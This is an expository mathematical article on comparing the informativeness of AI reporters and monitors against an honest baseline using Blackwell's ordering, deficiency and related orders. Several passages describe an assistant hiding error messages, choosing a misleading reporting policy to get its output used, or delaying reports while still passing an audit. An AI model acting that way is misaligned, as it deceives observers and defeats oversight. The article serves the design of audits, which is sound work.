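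The agent may have interests of its own too. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) considers a sender who commits to a reporting policy before the receiver responds. The sender reveals everything if its payoffs are fully aligned with the receiver's, nothing if they are fully opposed, and may reveal part of what it knows in cases between these. Suppose the assistant wants its output used as often as possible, and the observer loses 2 by using bad output. The assistant's best policy is then the alarm reporter's. "Ok" leaves the observer 67% sure of success, which is just enough for them to use the output, so they use it on 75% of jobs and gain nothing on average. The alarm reporter fails the test against the honest baseline, so an assistant with this goal would pass only if somebody enforced the test.

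### What the observer can still count on

The observer keeps the full guarantee if nobody else changes their behaviour. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that examples of harmful information compare two different games, and that one should instead place both situations in a single larger game. In that game, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only their own information improves.

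For instance, suppose Ann may or may not have learned the result before signing, and Ben cannot tell which. Signing is worthwhile for him as long as he thinks the chance that she has learned it is below about 59%. An informed Ann then signs only when she has lost, and can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07 = 8.54, compared with 7.07 if she is uninformed. If Ben thinks the chance is higher, he may refuse, and she then gets 5 whether or not she is informed. Ann never loses by being informed, because Ben behaves the same in both cases. But Ben can lose, since his expected payoff is only 3.54 if he signs and Ann is informed.

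The guarantee holds when other people respond to what the observer does, as long as their rule for responding stays the same. This is because an observer who copies the old choices will then get the old responses. The guarantee fails if the others see the new reports themselves, or change their plans because they know the observer sees the reports.

The states also have to include whatever the others have seen. Suppose Ann and Ben succeed only if they make the same decision about a job's output, and Ben always follows the baseline reporter, which is right 80% of the time. If Ann sees the same report, she can always match his decision. Suppose she instead sees a separate check that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The check is more informative about the job, but it matches Ben's report on only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of jobs. Even the true result would match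 his report on only 80%. If the states cover both the job's result and Ben's report, the separate check fails the test.

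## How often does the ordering give no verdict?

The ordering cannot rank the baseline and alarm reporters, because the alarm reporter's "error" is stronger evidence than the baseline's, but its "ok" is weaker. With even odds of failure beforehand, the chance of failure after an "error" is 80% for the baseline and 100% for the alarm reporter. After an "ok", it is 20% for the baseline and 33% for the alarm reporter.

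Observers with different needs prefer different reporters:

| Observer's decision | Payoffs | Baseline | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the output? | +1 after success, −3 after failure | 0.1 | 0 |
| Scrap the job? | +1 after failure, −9 after success | 0 | 0.25 |

The observer deciding whether to proceed needs the chance of failure to be at most 25%. The baseline's "ok" meets that standard, but the alarm reporter's doesn't. The observer deciding whether to scrap the job must be at least 90% sure that it failed. Only the alarm reporter's "error", which it gives on a quarter of jobs, makes them sure enough.

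Blackwell showed in 1953 that, with two states, the whole comparison can be described by two kinds of error, which here are false alarms and missed failures. The alarm reporter raises fewer false alarms than the baseline but misses more failures.

*On the Monotonicity of Information Costs* (Cheng and Kim, 2024) gives a short check for reporters with two words. It uses two ratios: how many times as likely "ok" is after a success as after a failure, and how many times as likely "error" is after a failure as after a success. One reporter dominates another exactly when both of its ratios are at least as high. The baseline's ratios are 4 and 4, and the alarm reporter's are 2 and infinity, so neither dominates the other.

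The other observers can be divided by their cutoff, the chance of failure above which they stop using the output. Observers with cutoffs between 20% and 60% do better with the baseline, and those with cutoffs between 60% and 100% do better with the alarm reporter. Neither reporter helps observers with cutoffs below 20%. Börgers (2023) proves in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* that the only cutoffs that need checking are the posteriors of the reporter that is supposed to dominate. The alarm reporter does worse than the baseline at its posterior of 33%, and the baseline does worse than the alarm reporter at its posterior of 80%, so neither dominates the other.

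### Garblings as an area

A reporter with two words is a point (a, b) in a square, where a is the probability of "ok" after a success and b is the probability of "ok" after a failure. Suppose a garbling keeps each "ok" with probability x and turns each "error" into "ok" with probability y. The new reporter is then the point

x(a, b) + y(1 − a, 1 − b).

Cheng and Kim point out that as x and y range from 0 to 1, the resulting reporters fill a parallelogram. Its corners are the original reporter, the same reporter with its words swapped, and the two reporters that each print only one word. The area is |a(1 − b) − b(1 − a)| = |a − b|, which is 0.6 for the baseline and 0.5 for the alarm reporter. The two parallelograms overlap, but neither contains the other.

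If we draw a and b uniformly at random, |a − b| averages 1/3. One random reporter therefore dominates another with probability 1/3, and the reverse is equally likely, so the ordering ranks two thirds of all pairs.

The shares are less favourable for an agent that has to match the honest baseline. Of the points in the square, 60% are garblings of the baseline and fail the informativeness test, 10% dominate the baseline and pass, and the remaining 30% are unranked against it and also fail. So a third of the failures among random reporters are cases where the reporter and the baseline are unranked.

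Random draws measure how demanding the ordering is, but they don't predict what real assistants will do. An assistant that hides some of the baseline's messages at random always produces a garbling of the baseline, and one that only adds messages always passes, however many states and signals there are. Unranked pairs arise when an agent gathers or reports its evidence differently from the baseline.

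### Why more states make rankings rare

Suppose a job can succeed, crash or produce corrupted output. A reporter with two words is then a point in a cube, whose three coordinates are its probabilities of saying "ok" in each state. A garbling still has only two adjustable numbers, x and y, so the garblings of the first reporter form a flat sheet inside the cube. The sheet has no volume, so the probability that a second reporter drawn at random lies on it is zero.

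*Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) describes the same restriction in terms of beliefs. The two posteriors of a two-signal experiment are the ends of a line segment in the triangle of possible beliefs, and the experiment dominates only other experiments whose posteriors all lie on that segment.

A small improvement can leave an assistant unranked against the baseline. Suppose the baseline prints "ok" after 80% of successes, 20% of crashes and 20% of corrupted outputs. An assistant for which these figures are 90%, 10% and 10% passes the test. If the assistant gets better at spotting corruption, so that the last figure falls to 5%, it fails. It now prints "ok" twice as often after a crash as after corruption, whereas the baseline prints it equally often after both.

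The observer who does worse with the improved assistant has unusual payoffs. Suppose the three states are equally likely and some repair gains 1 after a success, gains 16 after corruption and loses 17 after a crash. The baseline's reports are worth 0.2 per job to this observer, and the improved assistant's are worth nothing. The improved assistant prints "ok" 10% of the time on average both in a batch of 17 crashes and in a batch of one success and 16 corrupted outputs, so its reports don't help distinguish the two batches. The baseline's rates are 20% and 23.5%, respectively.

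If a policy has fewer signals than states, it has a blind spot: two different mixtures of states that give each signal the same probability. Garbling cannot remove the blind spot, so any baseline the policy dominates must share it. This holds even under Rosenthal's looser ordering, which allows garblings with negative entries. A typical baseline doesn't share the blind spot, so a policy needs at least as many linearly independent signals as there are states to dominate more than a negligible share of possible baselines. Signals are linearly independent if no signal's probabilities across the states are a weighted sum of the other signals' probabilities, even with negative weights.

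Enough signals make a ranking possible but not likely. With three states and three signals, let P be the agent's table. The share of all three-signal experiments that are garblings of P is the square of P's determinant, because a garbling has two free columns and multiplying by P scales the volume of each by |det P|. If each row of the table is drawn uniformly, the squared determinant averages 1/72. Either table in a pair could be a garbling of the other, so the ordering ranks one pair in 36, or about 2.8%.

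The figure is low because many conditions must hold at once. When P has as many signals as states and is invertible, the only garbling that could turn it into Q is P⁻¹Q. A single negative entry rules that matrix out, and *Comparison of Channels* (2016) uses this argument for a three-state example. With three signals, all nine entries must be non-negative. For the baseline and alarm reporters, the matrix has only four entries, but it contains −1/6 in one direction and −0.4 in the other.

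With more than two states, two-option problems also no longer represent every observer. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) gives an example that can be applied to two monitors. The revealing monitor names the true state on half of all jobs and prints "unknown" on the rest. The eliminating monitor always rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. Every observer with only two options does at least as well with the revealing monitor.

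But suppose there are three options, each of which gains 1 in two of the states and loses 5 in the third. The eliminating monitor always identifies an option that is safe, so the observer gets 1 per job. With the revealing monitor, every option is worth −1 on average after "unknown", so the observer gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. (The paper puts this figure at −2, a slip that doesn't affect its conclusion.)

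### Two states and many signals

Even with two states, rankings can become rare as the number of signals grows. Suppose all n signals are equally likely after a failure, and each reporter has its own distribution over them after a success. According to *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024), also by Cheng and Kim, the Blackwell ordering for these experiments is the same as *majorization*, a standard way of comparing how uneven two distributions are. With two signals, majorization ranks every pair of distributions.

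Physicists use majorization to decide which quantum states can be turned into which others, which led mathematicians to ask how often it ranks a random pair. *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization* (Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues, 2024) reviews a proof that the probability falls to zero as n, the number of signals, grows. *Entangled states are typically incomparable* (Jain, Kwan and Michelen, 2024) proves an explicit upper limit on this probability, which shrinks slowly. Earlier numerical experiments suggest that the true probability falls roughly as n to the power −0.41. If so, ten times as many signals would make a ranking about 2.6 times less likely.

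Most of these unranked pairs are close to being ranked. Cunden and colleagues also prove that as n grows, the share of the first distribution that must be altered to make it rank below the second typically shrinks toward zero. In the job example, changing how the baseline behaves after a tiny fraction of successes would usually be enough for the agent to pass.

### Why a single score doesn't settle it

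A single-number measure such as mutual information, the average reduction in entropy, ranks every pair. With even prior odds, the alarm reporter provides 0.311 bits and the baseline provides 0.278. But the alarm reporter doesn't dominate the baseline, and the observer deciding whether to proceed does worse by switching to the alarm reporter.

The baseline scores higher on other measures. The variance of its posteriors is 0.09, compared with 0.083 for the alarm reporter. Cheng and Kim call a measure *Blackwell monotone* if a more informative experiment never gets a lower value, and both the variance and the earlier score meet this definition. If one reporter dominated the other, it would score at least as high on both measures. Each reporter scores higher on one of them, so the pair is unranked. If the same reporter had scored higher on both, that would not have proved that a ranking exists.

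The scores differ because variance gives every cutoff the same weight, while mutual information gives more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 100%. At those cutoffs, only a message that makes the observer nearly certain can change the decision, and the alarm reporter's "error" makes the observer completely certain.

Mutual information also depends on the prior. If only 10% of jobs succeed, the baseline provides 0.105 bits and the alarm reporter 0.093, so the order reverses. Choosing a score therefore means choosing whose interests count and what prior those people hold.

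### Lehmann's example

The ordering can fail to rank two instruments even when one looks clearly more accurate. In *Comparing Location Experiments*, Lehmann (1988) studied readings that equal an unknown number plus random noise. Di Tillio and colleagues report that he found pairs with uniform noise that the ordering does not rank.

Suppose a log can use either of two clocks to record when a job failed. One is wrong by up to 30 minutes in either direction and the other by up to 45 minutes, with all errors in each range equally likely. Most people would prefer the 30-minute clock. Now suppose a backup runs during the first half of every hour, and an observer who thinks all failure times are equally likely wants to know only whether the job failed during a backup.

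The 30-minute clock doesn't help the observer tell whether the job failed during a backup. For any reading, the true time is equally likely to be anywhere in a full hour, and backups take up half of that hour. With the 45-minute clock, the true time lies somewhere in a 90-minute window. If the clock shows 12:45, the window runs from 12:00 to 13:30, and backups take up 60 of those 90 minutes, so the observer is 67% sure that the job failed during a backup. Over all readings, the observer's best guess is right about 58% of the time with this clock, compared with 50% with the more accurate 30-minute clock.

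The ordering ranks a clock that is wrong by up to 30 minutes above one that is wrong by up to 60 minutes, but not above one that is wrong by up to 45. Someone with the 30-minute clock can imitate the 60-minute clock by reading it and tossing a coin to decide whether to add or subtract half an hour.

Lehmann concluded that requiring dominance in all decision problems is "too strong to provide a reasonable basis for comparison". He proposed a weaker ordering based on fewer decision problems.

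### Combining two baselines

An operator might want an assistant to be at least as informative as the honest report and also at least as informative as the written rule that the alarm reporter follows. With two states, a single baseline can express both demands:

| Message | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "unclear" | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "error" | 0 | 0.5 |

Reading "unclear" as "error" gives the baseline reporter, and reading it as "ok" gives the alarm reporter. An agent passes against this table exactly when it passes against both reporters. Of the reporters that are garblings of both, the most informative prints "ok" after 6/7 of successes and 3/7 of failures.

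An ordering is a *lattice* if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Bertschinger and Rauh show that the Blackwell ordering is a lattice for two states but not for three or more. With two states, the least upper bound (the combined baseline) corresponds to the smallest convex shape that contains both parallelograms, and the greatest lower bound (the best common garbling) corresponds to their overlap. Both of these shapes always represent some experiment. With three states, the shapes are solids, and their overlap may not represent any experiment.

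Their counterexample can again be described with two monitors. Each monitor always prints a true message that rules out one state, so two messages are possible in each state. The first monitor prints "not corrupted" after two thirds of successes, "not a success" after two thirds of crashes and "not a crash" after two thirds of corrupted outputs. The second monitor prints the same messages, but with the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 swapped in each state. No common garbling of the two monitors is at least as informative as all their other common garblings.

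The missing upper bounds matter more for the test. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that for some finite lists of baselines, no single baseline is equivalent to the whole list, so an auditor who wants to enforce the whole list has to test the agent against each baseline.

### What an unranked result means

An agent that fails the informativeness test may have discarded information or may only have different information. To find out which, an auditor can run the test in reverse and check whether the agent's experiment is a garbling of the baseline's. The suppressing reporter's experiment is a garbling, but the alarm reporter's is not, and some observers prefer it to the baseline.

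Failing to dominate an honest baseline is not in itself evidence of deception, because an honest assistant with a different sensor, or one that is more cautious about saying "error", can easily be unranked against that baseline. But an unranked result doesn't rule out deception either. An assistant whose objective is to have people use its output as often as possible may choose the alarm reporter's policy, as the last section showed.

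*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again (2019)* shows that two unranked experiments can become ranked when each is combined with the same independent source of information. The baseline and alarm reporters stay unranked if that source is never conclusive, because the baseline's "ok" combined with the source's best evidence of success is still stronger evidence of success than any the alarm reporter can give with the same source, while only the alarm reporter can prove a failure.

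A rule that rejects every agent that fails the test would reject many that most observers would prefer to the honest baseline. Suppose an assistant catches every failure but also prints "error" after some successes. It passes against the baseline if it does this after 25% of successes, but fails the test at 26%. At 26%, the only observers who do worse than with the baseline are those who scrap a job when the chance of failure exceeds a cutoff between about 77% and 80%. If scrapping a failed job gains them 1, they lose at most 0.015 per job. Everyone with a lower cutoff does better with the assistant than with the baseline, which misses a fifth of all failures.

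Rankings are most fragile when one of the baseline's messages makes the outcome certain. Suppose the baseline is the alarm reporter, which misses half of all failures but never raises a false alarm, and an assistant catches every failure but raises one false alarm per million successes. The assistant fails the test because it is worse for observers who lose more than 500,000 times as much by scrapping a good job as they gain by scrapping a failed one. An assistant that never raised a false alarm would pass, but no realistic amount of data could distinguish it from one with a false-alarm rate slightly below one in a million, which would fail.

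## What can be used when the ordering gives no verdict?

When the exact test gives no verdict, an auditor can use one of several weaker comparisons, but each leaves some observers unprotected. The unprotected observers are people with a great deal at stake under one comparison, people with unusual goals under another, and people who have to act after a single report under others.

### How far short does the agent fall?

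The most direct relaxation measures how well the agent's signals can imitate the baseline's. Let P be the agent's experiment and Q the baseline's. For each garbling K, compare PK with Q in every state, and take the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of signals. With two words, this is just the gap in the probability of "ok". The *deficiency* of P relative to Q, a measure that the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced, is the error in the worst state under the best garbling:

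δ(P, Q) = min_K max_θ ½ Σₜ |(PK)(t | θ) − Q(t | θ)|.

It is zero exactly when the agent passes the informativeness test, and linear programming can compute it. Liu leaves out the factor of ½, so all of Liu's values are twice as large.

The ordering does not rank the alarm reporter against the honest baseline, but the alarm reporter can imitate the baseline fairly well. The best imitation leaves every "error" alone and changes a third of the "ok" messages to "error". It then prints "ok" after 2/3 of successes and 1/3 of failures, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for the baseline. Both gaps are 2/15, or about 0.133. Changing more "ok" messages would narrow the gap after failures but widen it after successes, so the deficiency is 2/15.

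In the other direction, the baseline best imitates the alarm reporter by changing half of its own "error" messages to "ok". The result is the suppressing reporter, which prints "ok" after 0.9 of successes and 0.6 of failures. The alarm reporter prints "ok" after all successes and 0.5 of failures. Each rate differs by 0.1, so the deficiency is 0.1.

Deficiency limits what any observer can lose, provided that their payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Take the observer's best strategy with the baseline and apply it to the imitated signals. In each state, the probability of choosing any set of options changes by at most δ, so the expected payoff changes by at most δ too. Therefore

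V(P) ≥ V(Q) − δ(P, Q)

for every prior and every decision problem with payoffs in that range.

Some observer always loses the full amount. Suppose an observer scores 1 for correctly guessing whether a job succeeded. If they think a third of jobs succeed, they are right on 80% of jobs with the baseline and 66.7% with the alarm reporter, a difference of 2/15. If they think 80% of jobs succeed, they are right on 90% with the alarm reporter and 80% with the baseline, a difference of 0.1.

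Deficiency also separates near misses from serious failures, which the exact test cannot do:

| Policy compared with the honest baseline | Deficiency |
|---|---|
| Reversed reporter | 0 |
| Catches every failure, but prints "error" after 26% of successes | 0.006 |
| Alarm reporter | 0.133 |
| Suppressing reporter | 0.2 |
| Reveals the true state on one job in ten, otherwise prints "unknown" | 0.25 |
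| Silence | 0.3 |

The guarantee weakens as the stakes rise, because the largest possible loss is Mδ when payoffs span a range of M instead of 1. The assistant that catches every failure and raises one false alarm per million successes has a deficiency of about 0.0000005 relative to the alarm reporter. That is negligible for most people, but someone whose payoffs span a million could lose as much as 0.5 per job.

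The observer in the running example gains 1 from good output and loses 2 from bad output. The two are equally likely, so the range of their payoffs averages 1.5 across the two states. Switching from the baseline to the alarm reporter can therefore lower their expected payoff by at most 1.5 × 2/15 = 0.2 per job. Even with these modest stakes, the switch causes that full loss, which is everything the baseline's reports were worth to the observer.

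An auditor who tolerates a small deficiency also lets the agent hide some information. If the limit is 0.01, an assistant could hide about one error message in 59, otherwise follow the baseline, and still pass.

### Leaving out unusual goals

Another approach is to protect only observers with *monotone* goals. When the states and the options are each put in order, a goal is monotone if an option that beats a lower one in some state also beats it in every higher state. Someone deciding whether a job failed before or after a deadline has a monotone goal. The observer from the previous section who wanted to know whether the job failed during one of the hourly backups does not, because the right answer switches back and forth as the failure time gets later.

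Lehmann's order compares experiments for monotone goals. It applies when higher signals are relatively more likely in higher states (the *monotone likelihood ratio property*). For each true state θ, the comparison matches a reading y from one instrument to the reading with the same rank on the other, where a reading is ranked among those its instrument could give in that state. The other instrument is more *accurate* if, for every fixed y, the matched reading rises with θ.

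The two clocks from the previous section show how this works. If the 45-minute clock reads y when the true time is θ, the matched reading on the 30-minute clock is

θ + (30/45)(y − θ) = (2/3)y + (1/3)θ.

The matched reading is a third of the way from y to the true time θ, so it rises with θ. Lehmann's order therefore ranks the 30-minute clock above the 45-minute one.

Di Tillio and colleagues give a simple version for three ordered states and an agent with two signals. They allow a slightly wider class of goals, in which, if the highest option in a run of options is the best of that run in one state, it must stay the best of that run in higher states. If the agent's signals have the monotone likelihood ratio property, the agent is at least as good as the baseline for every such goal exactly when, for each pair of neighbouring states, all of the baseline's likelihood ratios lie between the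 agent's two.

This rescues the improved assistant from the previous section, which got better at spotting corrupted output and failed the exact test as a result. It prints "ok" after 90% of successes, 10% of crashes and 5% of corrupted outputs, while the baseline's figures are 80%, 20% and 20%. Order the states from corruption to crash to success, on the view that using corrupted output is worse than finding no output. The ratios are then:

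| Message | Crash relative to corruption | Success relative to crash |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's "ok" | 2 | 9 |
| Assistant's "error" | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Baseline's "ok" | 1 | 4 |
| Baseline's "error" | 1 | 0.25 |

Every baseline ratio lies between the assistant's two ratios, so no observer with a monotone goal loses. The observer who did lose had a goal that isn't monotone in this order, because that observer gained from a repair after corruption, lost heavily after a crash and gained again after a success.

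But the verdict depends on how the states are ordered. If crashes rank below corrupted outputs, the same observer's goal becomes monotone, since a repair is bad in the lowest state and good in the other two. The assistant's signals then lack the monotone likelihood ratio property, because "ok" favours success over corruption more than "error" does, but favours corruption over a crash less. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that when this property fails, the comparison becomes the same as Blackwell's, so the assistant fails again. This is because some observer with a monotone goal is indifferent between two options after either of the agent's signals, and so gains nothing from them.

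The right order depends on both the observer and the facts. In an example from the same paper, a firm decides how much to invest before an election. It profits most from a centrist parliament, less from a right-wing one and least from a left-wing one. A poll of how far voters lean left or right puts the centre in the middle, so it does not have the monotone likelihood ratio property in the firm's order.

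Restricting goals in this way cannot help with the baseline and alarm reporters, because Lehmann's order coincides with Blackwell's when there are only two states, as Chen (2025) notes in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*. Chen also studies an order in which the higher-ranked experiment is never worse for anyone with just two options, whichever way they rank the states. The same holds for some people with more options, such as those whose options can be arranged so that, for any belief, the expected payoff rises to a peak and then falls. This order would rank the revealing monitor of the previous section above the eliminating one, even though the observer who had three options and needed to rule one out would do worse with it.

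### Settling for a fraction of the value

An agent may be better than the baseline some of the time and useless otherwise. *Weighted Garbling* calls P *conditionally more informative* than Q with probability α if one can use P's signals to select a share α of cases in which P is at least as informative as Q. The share must be the same in every state, so that being selected reveals nothing about the state.

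Suppose we take the reporter that reveals the true state on one job in ten and prints "unknown" on the rest. If we select all its revealing messages and a random 2/27 of its "unknown" ones, we keep a sixth of the jobs in each state, and 60% of the selected messages reveal the truth. Someone who tosses a coin on the other 40% will be right 80% of the time in each state, the same as with the baseline.

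An observer can therefore match the baseline on a sixth of jobs and fall back on their prior for the rest. This guarantees them at least a sixth of what the baseline's reports would have been worth. The paper proves that the largest possible α is always the best guarantee that holds across all priors and decision problems. An observer who starts with even odds and has to guess the state gets only that minimum, because the reporter raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points and the baseline raises it by 30.

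With two states, some positive fraction is guaranteed exactly when the baseline's most extreme posteriors lie within the range of the agent's posteriors. With more states, the baseline's posteriors must lie within the smallest convex shape that contains the agent's. This is much easier to check than the exact condition because it ignores how often each posterior occurs, but for the same reason it reveals little about quality. An agent that revealed the truth once in a million jobs would also pass, with a tiny guaranteed fraction, so an auditor should also ask for the fraction.

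The alarm reporter does not guarantee any fraction of the baseline's value, because its "ok" never makes anyone as confident of success as the baseline's "ok" does. The weighted comparison therefore ranks it below the reporter that mostly prints "unknown". Deficiency, where lower is better, ranks them the other way, with 0.133 for the alarm reporter and 0.25 for the other. Deficiency limits how much an observer can lose, while the weighted comparison limits the proportion they can lose, which is more useful for people with very large stakes.

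The relation is more useful if the observer can wait. *Weighted Garbling* also considers a person who can observe something many times, as its condition keeps changing, before making one irreversible choice about it. If P ranks above Q in the weighted sense, then P is at least as good as Q when the deadline is far enough away, provided the person's starting belief is not too extreme. Somebody choosing when to move a service to a new server could ignore every "unknown" message and wait for a conclusive one.

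### Judging the record instead of the job

Rosenthal's prior-free order is for an observer who sees the share of each signal over infinitely many jobs and judges each option by its worst case. The observer starts with a set of possible distributions of states instead of a prior, and discards any distribution that could not have produced the observed shares.

Suppose an assistant prints "error" after every failure without naming the cause, and errors appear on 30% of jobs. An auditor is considering a repair whose payoff is 1 for every crash it prevents, minus 0.1 per job. For all the auditor knows, every failure was a corrupted output, so in the worst case the repair loses 0.1 per job, and the auditor declines it. If the baseline would have named the causes and shown that 20% of jobs crash, the auditor would have chosen the repair and gained 0.1 per job.

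Under this order, the agent does at least as well as the baseline exactly when any two mixtures of states that the auditor cannot distinguish using the agent's signals are also indistinguishable using the baseline's. With two states, the auditor can work out the success rate from any agent whose signals depend on the state, so the baseline, suppressing, reversed and alarm reporters all tie.

This order gives a verdict on the alarm reporter, but it has a serious drawback, because it ignores the harm that suppression does to an engineer deciding about a single job.

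The tie also disappears when the record is finite. If half of all jobs succeed, an auditor needs three times as many jobs to estimate the success rate from the suppressing reporter's messages as from the baseline's, for the same precision. The auditor must also know the agent's table of probabilities exactly.

### Waiting for more reports

Many independent reports about the same job can produce a ranking where single reports do not. Suppose a reporter reveals the true result half the time and otherwise prints "unknown", and that it and the baseline can both check the same job repeatedly, with independent errors. An observer with even odds then guesses correctly at these rates:

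| Reports on the job | Half-revealing reporter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 89.6% |

A second baseline report doesn't help this observer, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it out. The half-revealing reporter leaves only the posteriors 0, 0.5 and 1, so this one comparison is enough to determine whether it dominates the baseline for every observer. It is unranked against the baseline after one report and dominates it after two or more.

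Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, say that P dominates Q *in large samples* if, from some number n onwards, n reports from P are always at least as informative as n reports from Q. They attribute the family of examples used here to Azrieli. Dominance can appear and disappear as reports are added before it becomes permanent. Against a baseline that is right 90% of the time, the half-revealing reporter dominates with six or eight reports, but not with seven or nine, and dominates from ten onwards.

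For two states, they characterize the relation using *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how different an agent's signals are in the two states. For t other than 1, the divergence is

R_t(θ ‖ θ′) = (1 / (t − 1)) log Σₛ P(s | θ)^t P(s | θ′)^(1−t),

and at t = 1 it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of θ when θ is true. Larger values of t give more weight to the strongest evidence for θ. P dominates Q in large samples exactly when its divergences are higher at every t above 0 and in both directions, from success to failure and from failure to success. The theorem requires that no signal of Q rules out a state, and that the strongest evidence available for each state differs between P and Q.

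Divergences add up over independent reports, so n reports have n times the divergence of one. Each divergence also increases with the expected payoff in a particular decision problem. If the baseline has the higher divergence at some t, an observer facing that problem will prefer the baseline however many reports arrive, so higher divergences are necessary. To show that they are also sufficient given enough reports, Mu and colleagues use the theory of large deviations, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual run of signals shrinks as the run gets longer. They also give a number of reports that is always enough, though they say it is far from tight.

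Divergences can also be used to estimate how many reports from one reporter can replace one from another. In the long run, each report from the suppressing reporter is guaranteed to be as informative as at least 0.27 baseline reports, so about four of them can replace one baseline report.

The ordering cannot rank the alarm reporter against the baseline, however many reports each gives. Each "ok" from the baseline multiplies the odds of success by 4, while each "ok" from the alarm reporter only doubles them, but only the alarm reporter can prove a failure.

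Mu and colleagues also discuss an older criterion, due to Moscarini and Smith, that does rank this pair. It lets the required number of reports depend on the decision and considers only decisions with finitely many options. The alarm reporter ranks higher because the chance that it never reveals a failure halves with every report, while the baseline's chance of misleading the observer shrinks more slowly. But someone who would lose a million by using bad output and gain 1 by using good output could act on ten "ok" messages in a row from the baseline and would need twenty from the alarm reporter, so with ten reports this person would still prefer the baseline.

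All of this requires independent errors, so an assistant gains nothing by rereading the same faulty log.

### A counterexample with three states

Mu and colleagues conjectured that similar inequalities would settle the question for more than two states. In September 2026, Liu disproved this with two monitors that watch an AI agent. The agent may execute its task honestly or deviate in one of two ways, and each monitor shows red or blue:

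| State | Monitor P shows red | Monitor Q shows red |
|---|---|---|
| Honest execution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First deviation | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Second deviation | 4/5 | 11/15 |

Monitor P satisfies every condition in the conjecture, yet no number of reports makes it at least as informative as monitor Q.

To see why, we can divide each colour's probability under each of the two deviations by its probability under honest execution. The resulting ratios are 2/5 and 8/5 for monitor P's red, 8/5 and 2/5 for its blue, and 6/5 and 8/15 for monitor Q's blue. Each pair multiplies to 16/25, so the three pairs, plotted as points, lie on the curve xy = 16/25. Garbling monitor P's signals produces weighted averages of its points. Because the curve bends, an average of different points on it lies strictly above it. Monitor Q's blue could therefore come only from a signal of monitor P with exactly the same ratios,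 and monitor P has no such signal.

The same obstacle remains after n reports. Every sequence of colours from monitor P now has ratios that multiply to (16/25)ⁿ, and so does an unbroken run of n blues from monitor Q. Only a sequence from monitor P with the same two ratios could reproduce that run. If the sequence contains m blues, this would require

4²ᵐ = 9ⁿ,

which is impossible because the left side is a power of 2 and the right side is a power of 3.

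Liu also describes an observer who does worse with monitor P than with monitor Q after a single report. The three states are equally likely, and the observer gains 2 by leaving an honest agent running, 1 by auditing a deviating one and nothing otherwise. After either colour from P, auditing the agent and leaving it running have the same expected gain, so the observer expects 2/3, the same as with no monitor. With Q, the observer expects 32/45, or about 0.71.

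The counterexample depends on an exact tie. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, had already proved a close variant of the conjecture for any finite number of states. Their version also requires strict inequalities for certain limits of the divergences. The two monitors tie on one of these limits, which measures the strongest evidence for honesty against both deviations together. If monitor Q showed a random colour, however rarely, the tie would break and monitor P would dominate it in large samples. Haapasalo (2026), in *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments*, extends these conditions to signals with a continuous range of values, such as clock readings.

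Deficiency shows how little most observers lose by using monitor P instead of monitor Q. P's deficiency relative to Q is 1/30 after one report and shrinks towards zero with more reports, because enough of them identify the state almost perfectly. The exact ordering still gives no verdict, however many reports accumulate, even though the difference soon matters only to people with enormous stakes.

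### What each substitute needs to know about the observer

The informativeness test needed no information about the observer's prior or goals. Each substitute gives up part of that independence:

| Comparison | What its user must know about the observer | Alarm reporter against the honest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | An upper limit on the stakes | Loses at most 0.133 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 |
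| Lehmann's order | How they rank the states, and that their goal is monotone | No verdict |
| Weighted garbling | That a fraction of the baseline's value is enough, or that they can wait | No verdict |
| Prior-free order | That they make one decision about all jobs, from a long record | Tie |
| Large-sample dominance | That they will see enough independent reports before acting | No verdict |

Deficiency seems the best substitute when nobody can describe the audience in detail. A limit on the stakes is a single number, which a developer can publish next to the result so that people with more to lose know the promise does not cover them. Lehmann's order suits a narrower purpose, such as a log that everybody reads to find out how late or how severe a failure was. The large-sample comparison suits choosing a sensor that will take many readings better than judging an assistant that reports once.

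An agent can also use any restriction on the observers to work out which ones it can safely ignore. If an assistant had to pass only the prior-free comparison, it could hide half its error messages from every engineer and still tie with the honest baseline.

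## How could the test be applied to an agent that acts over time?

So far the assistant has sent one report per job. An agent that works for several days produces a sequence of signals, such as messages, file changes and log entries, and the observer may have to act before the sequence ends. To extend the test, we can treat everything the observer has seen so far, the *history*, as one signal. If the agent's signals on n days are s₁, …, sₙ, its policy gives that history the probability

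P(s₁, …, sₙ | θ) = P(s₁ | θ) × P(s₂ | s₁, θ) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, θ).

These probabilities form an experiment whose signals are whole histories, and the test can compare it with the baseline policy's experiment. The state has to be a fact the agent's later actions cannot change, such as whether the job had failed by noon on the first day. Otherwise the two policies would produce different states as well as different signals.

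### Telling everything too late

Suppose the baseline reporter prints its word on day 1 and nothing on day 2. A delaying assistant prints "working" on day 1 whatever has happened, and the true result on day 2. Its complete history reveals the state, so it passes against every baseline. But an observer who has to decide on day 1 learns nothing from it. The payoffs for the observer who gains 1 from good output and loses 2 from bad output are:

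| Decision due | Baseline | Delaying assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Day 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Testing complete histories therefore protects only observers who can wait until the end.

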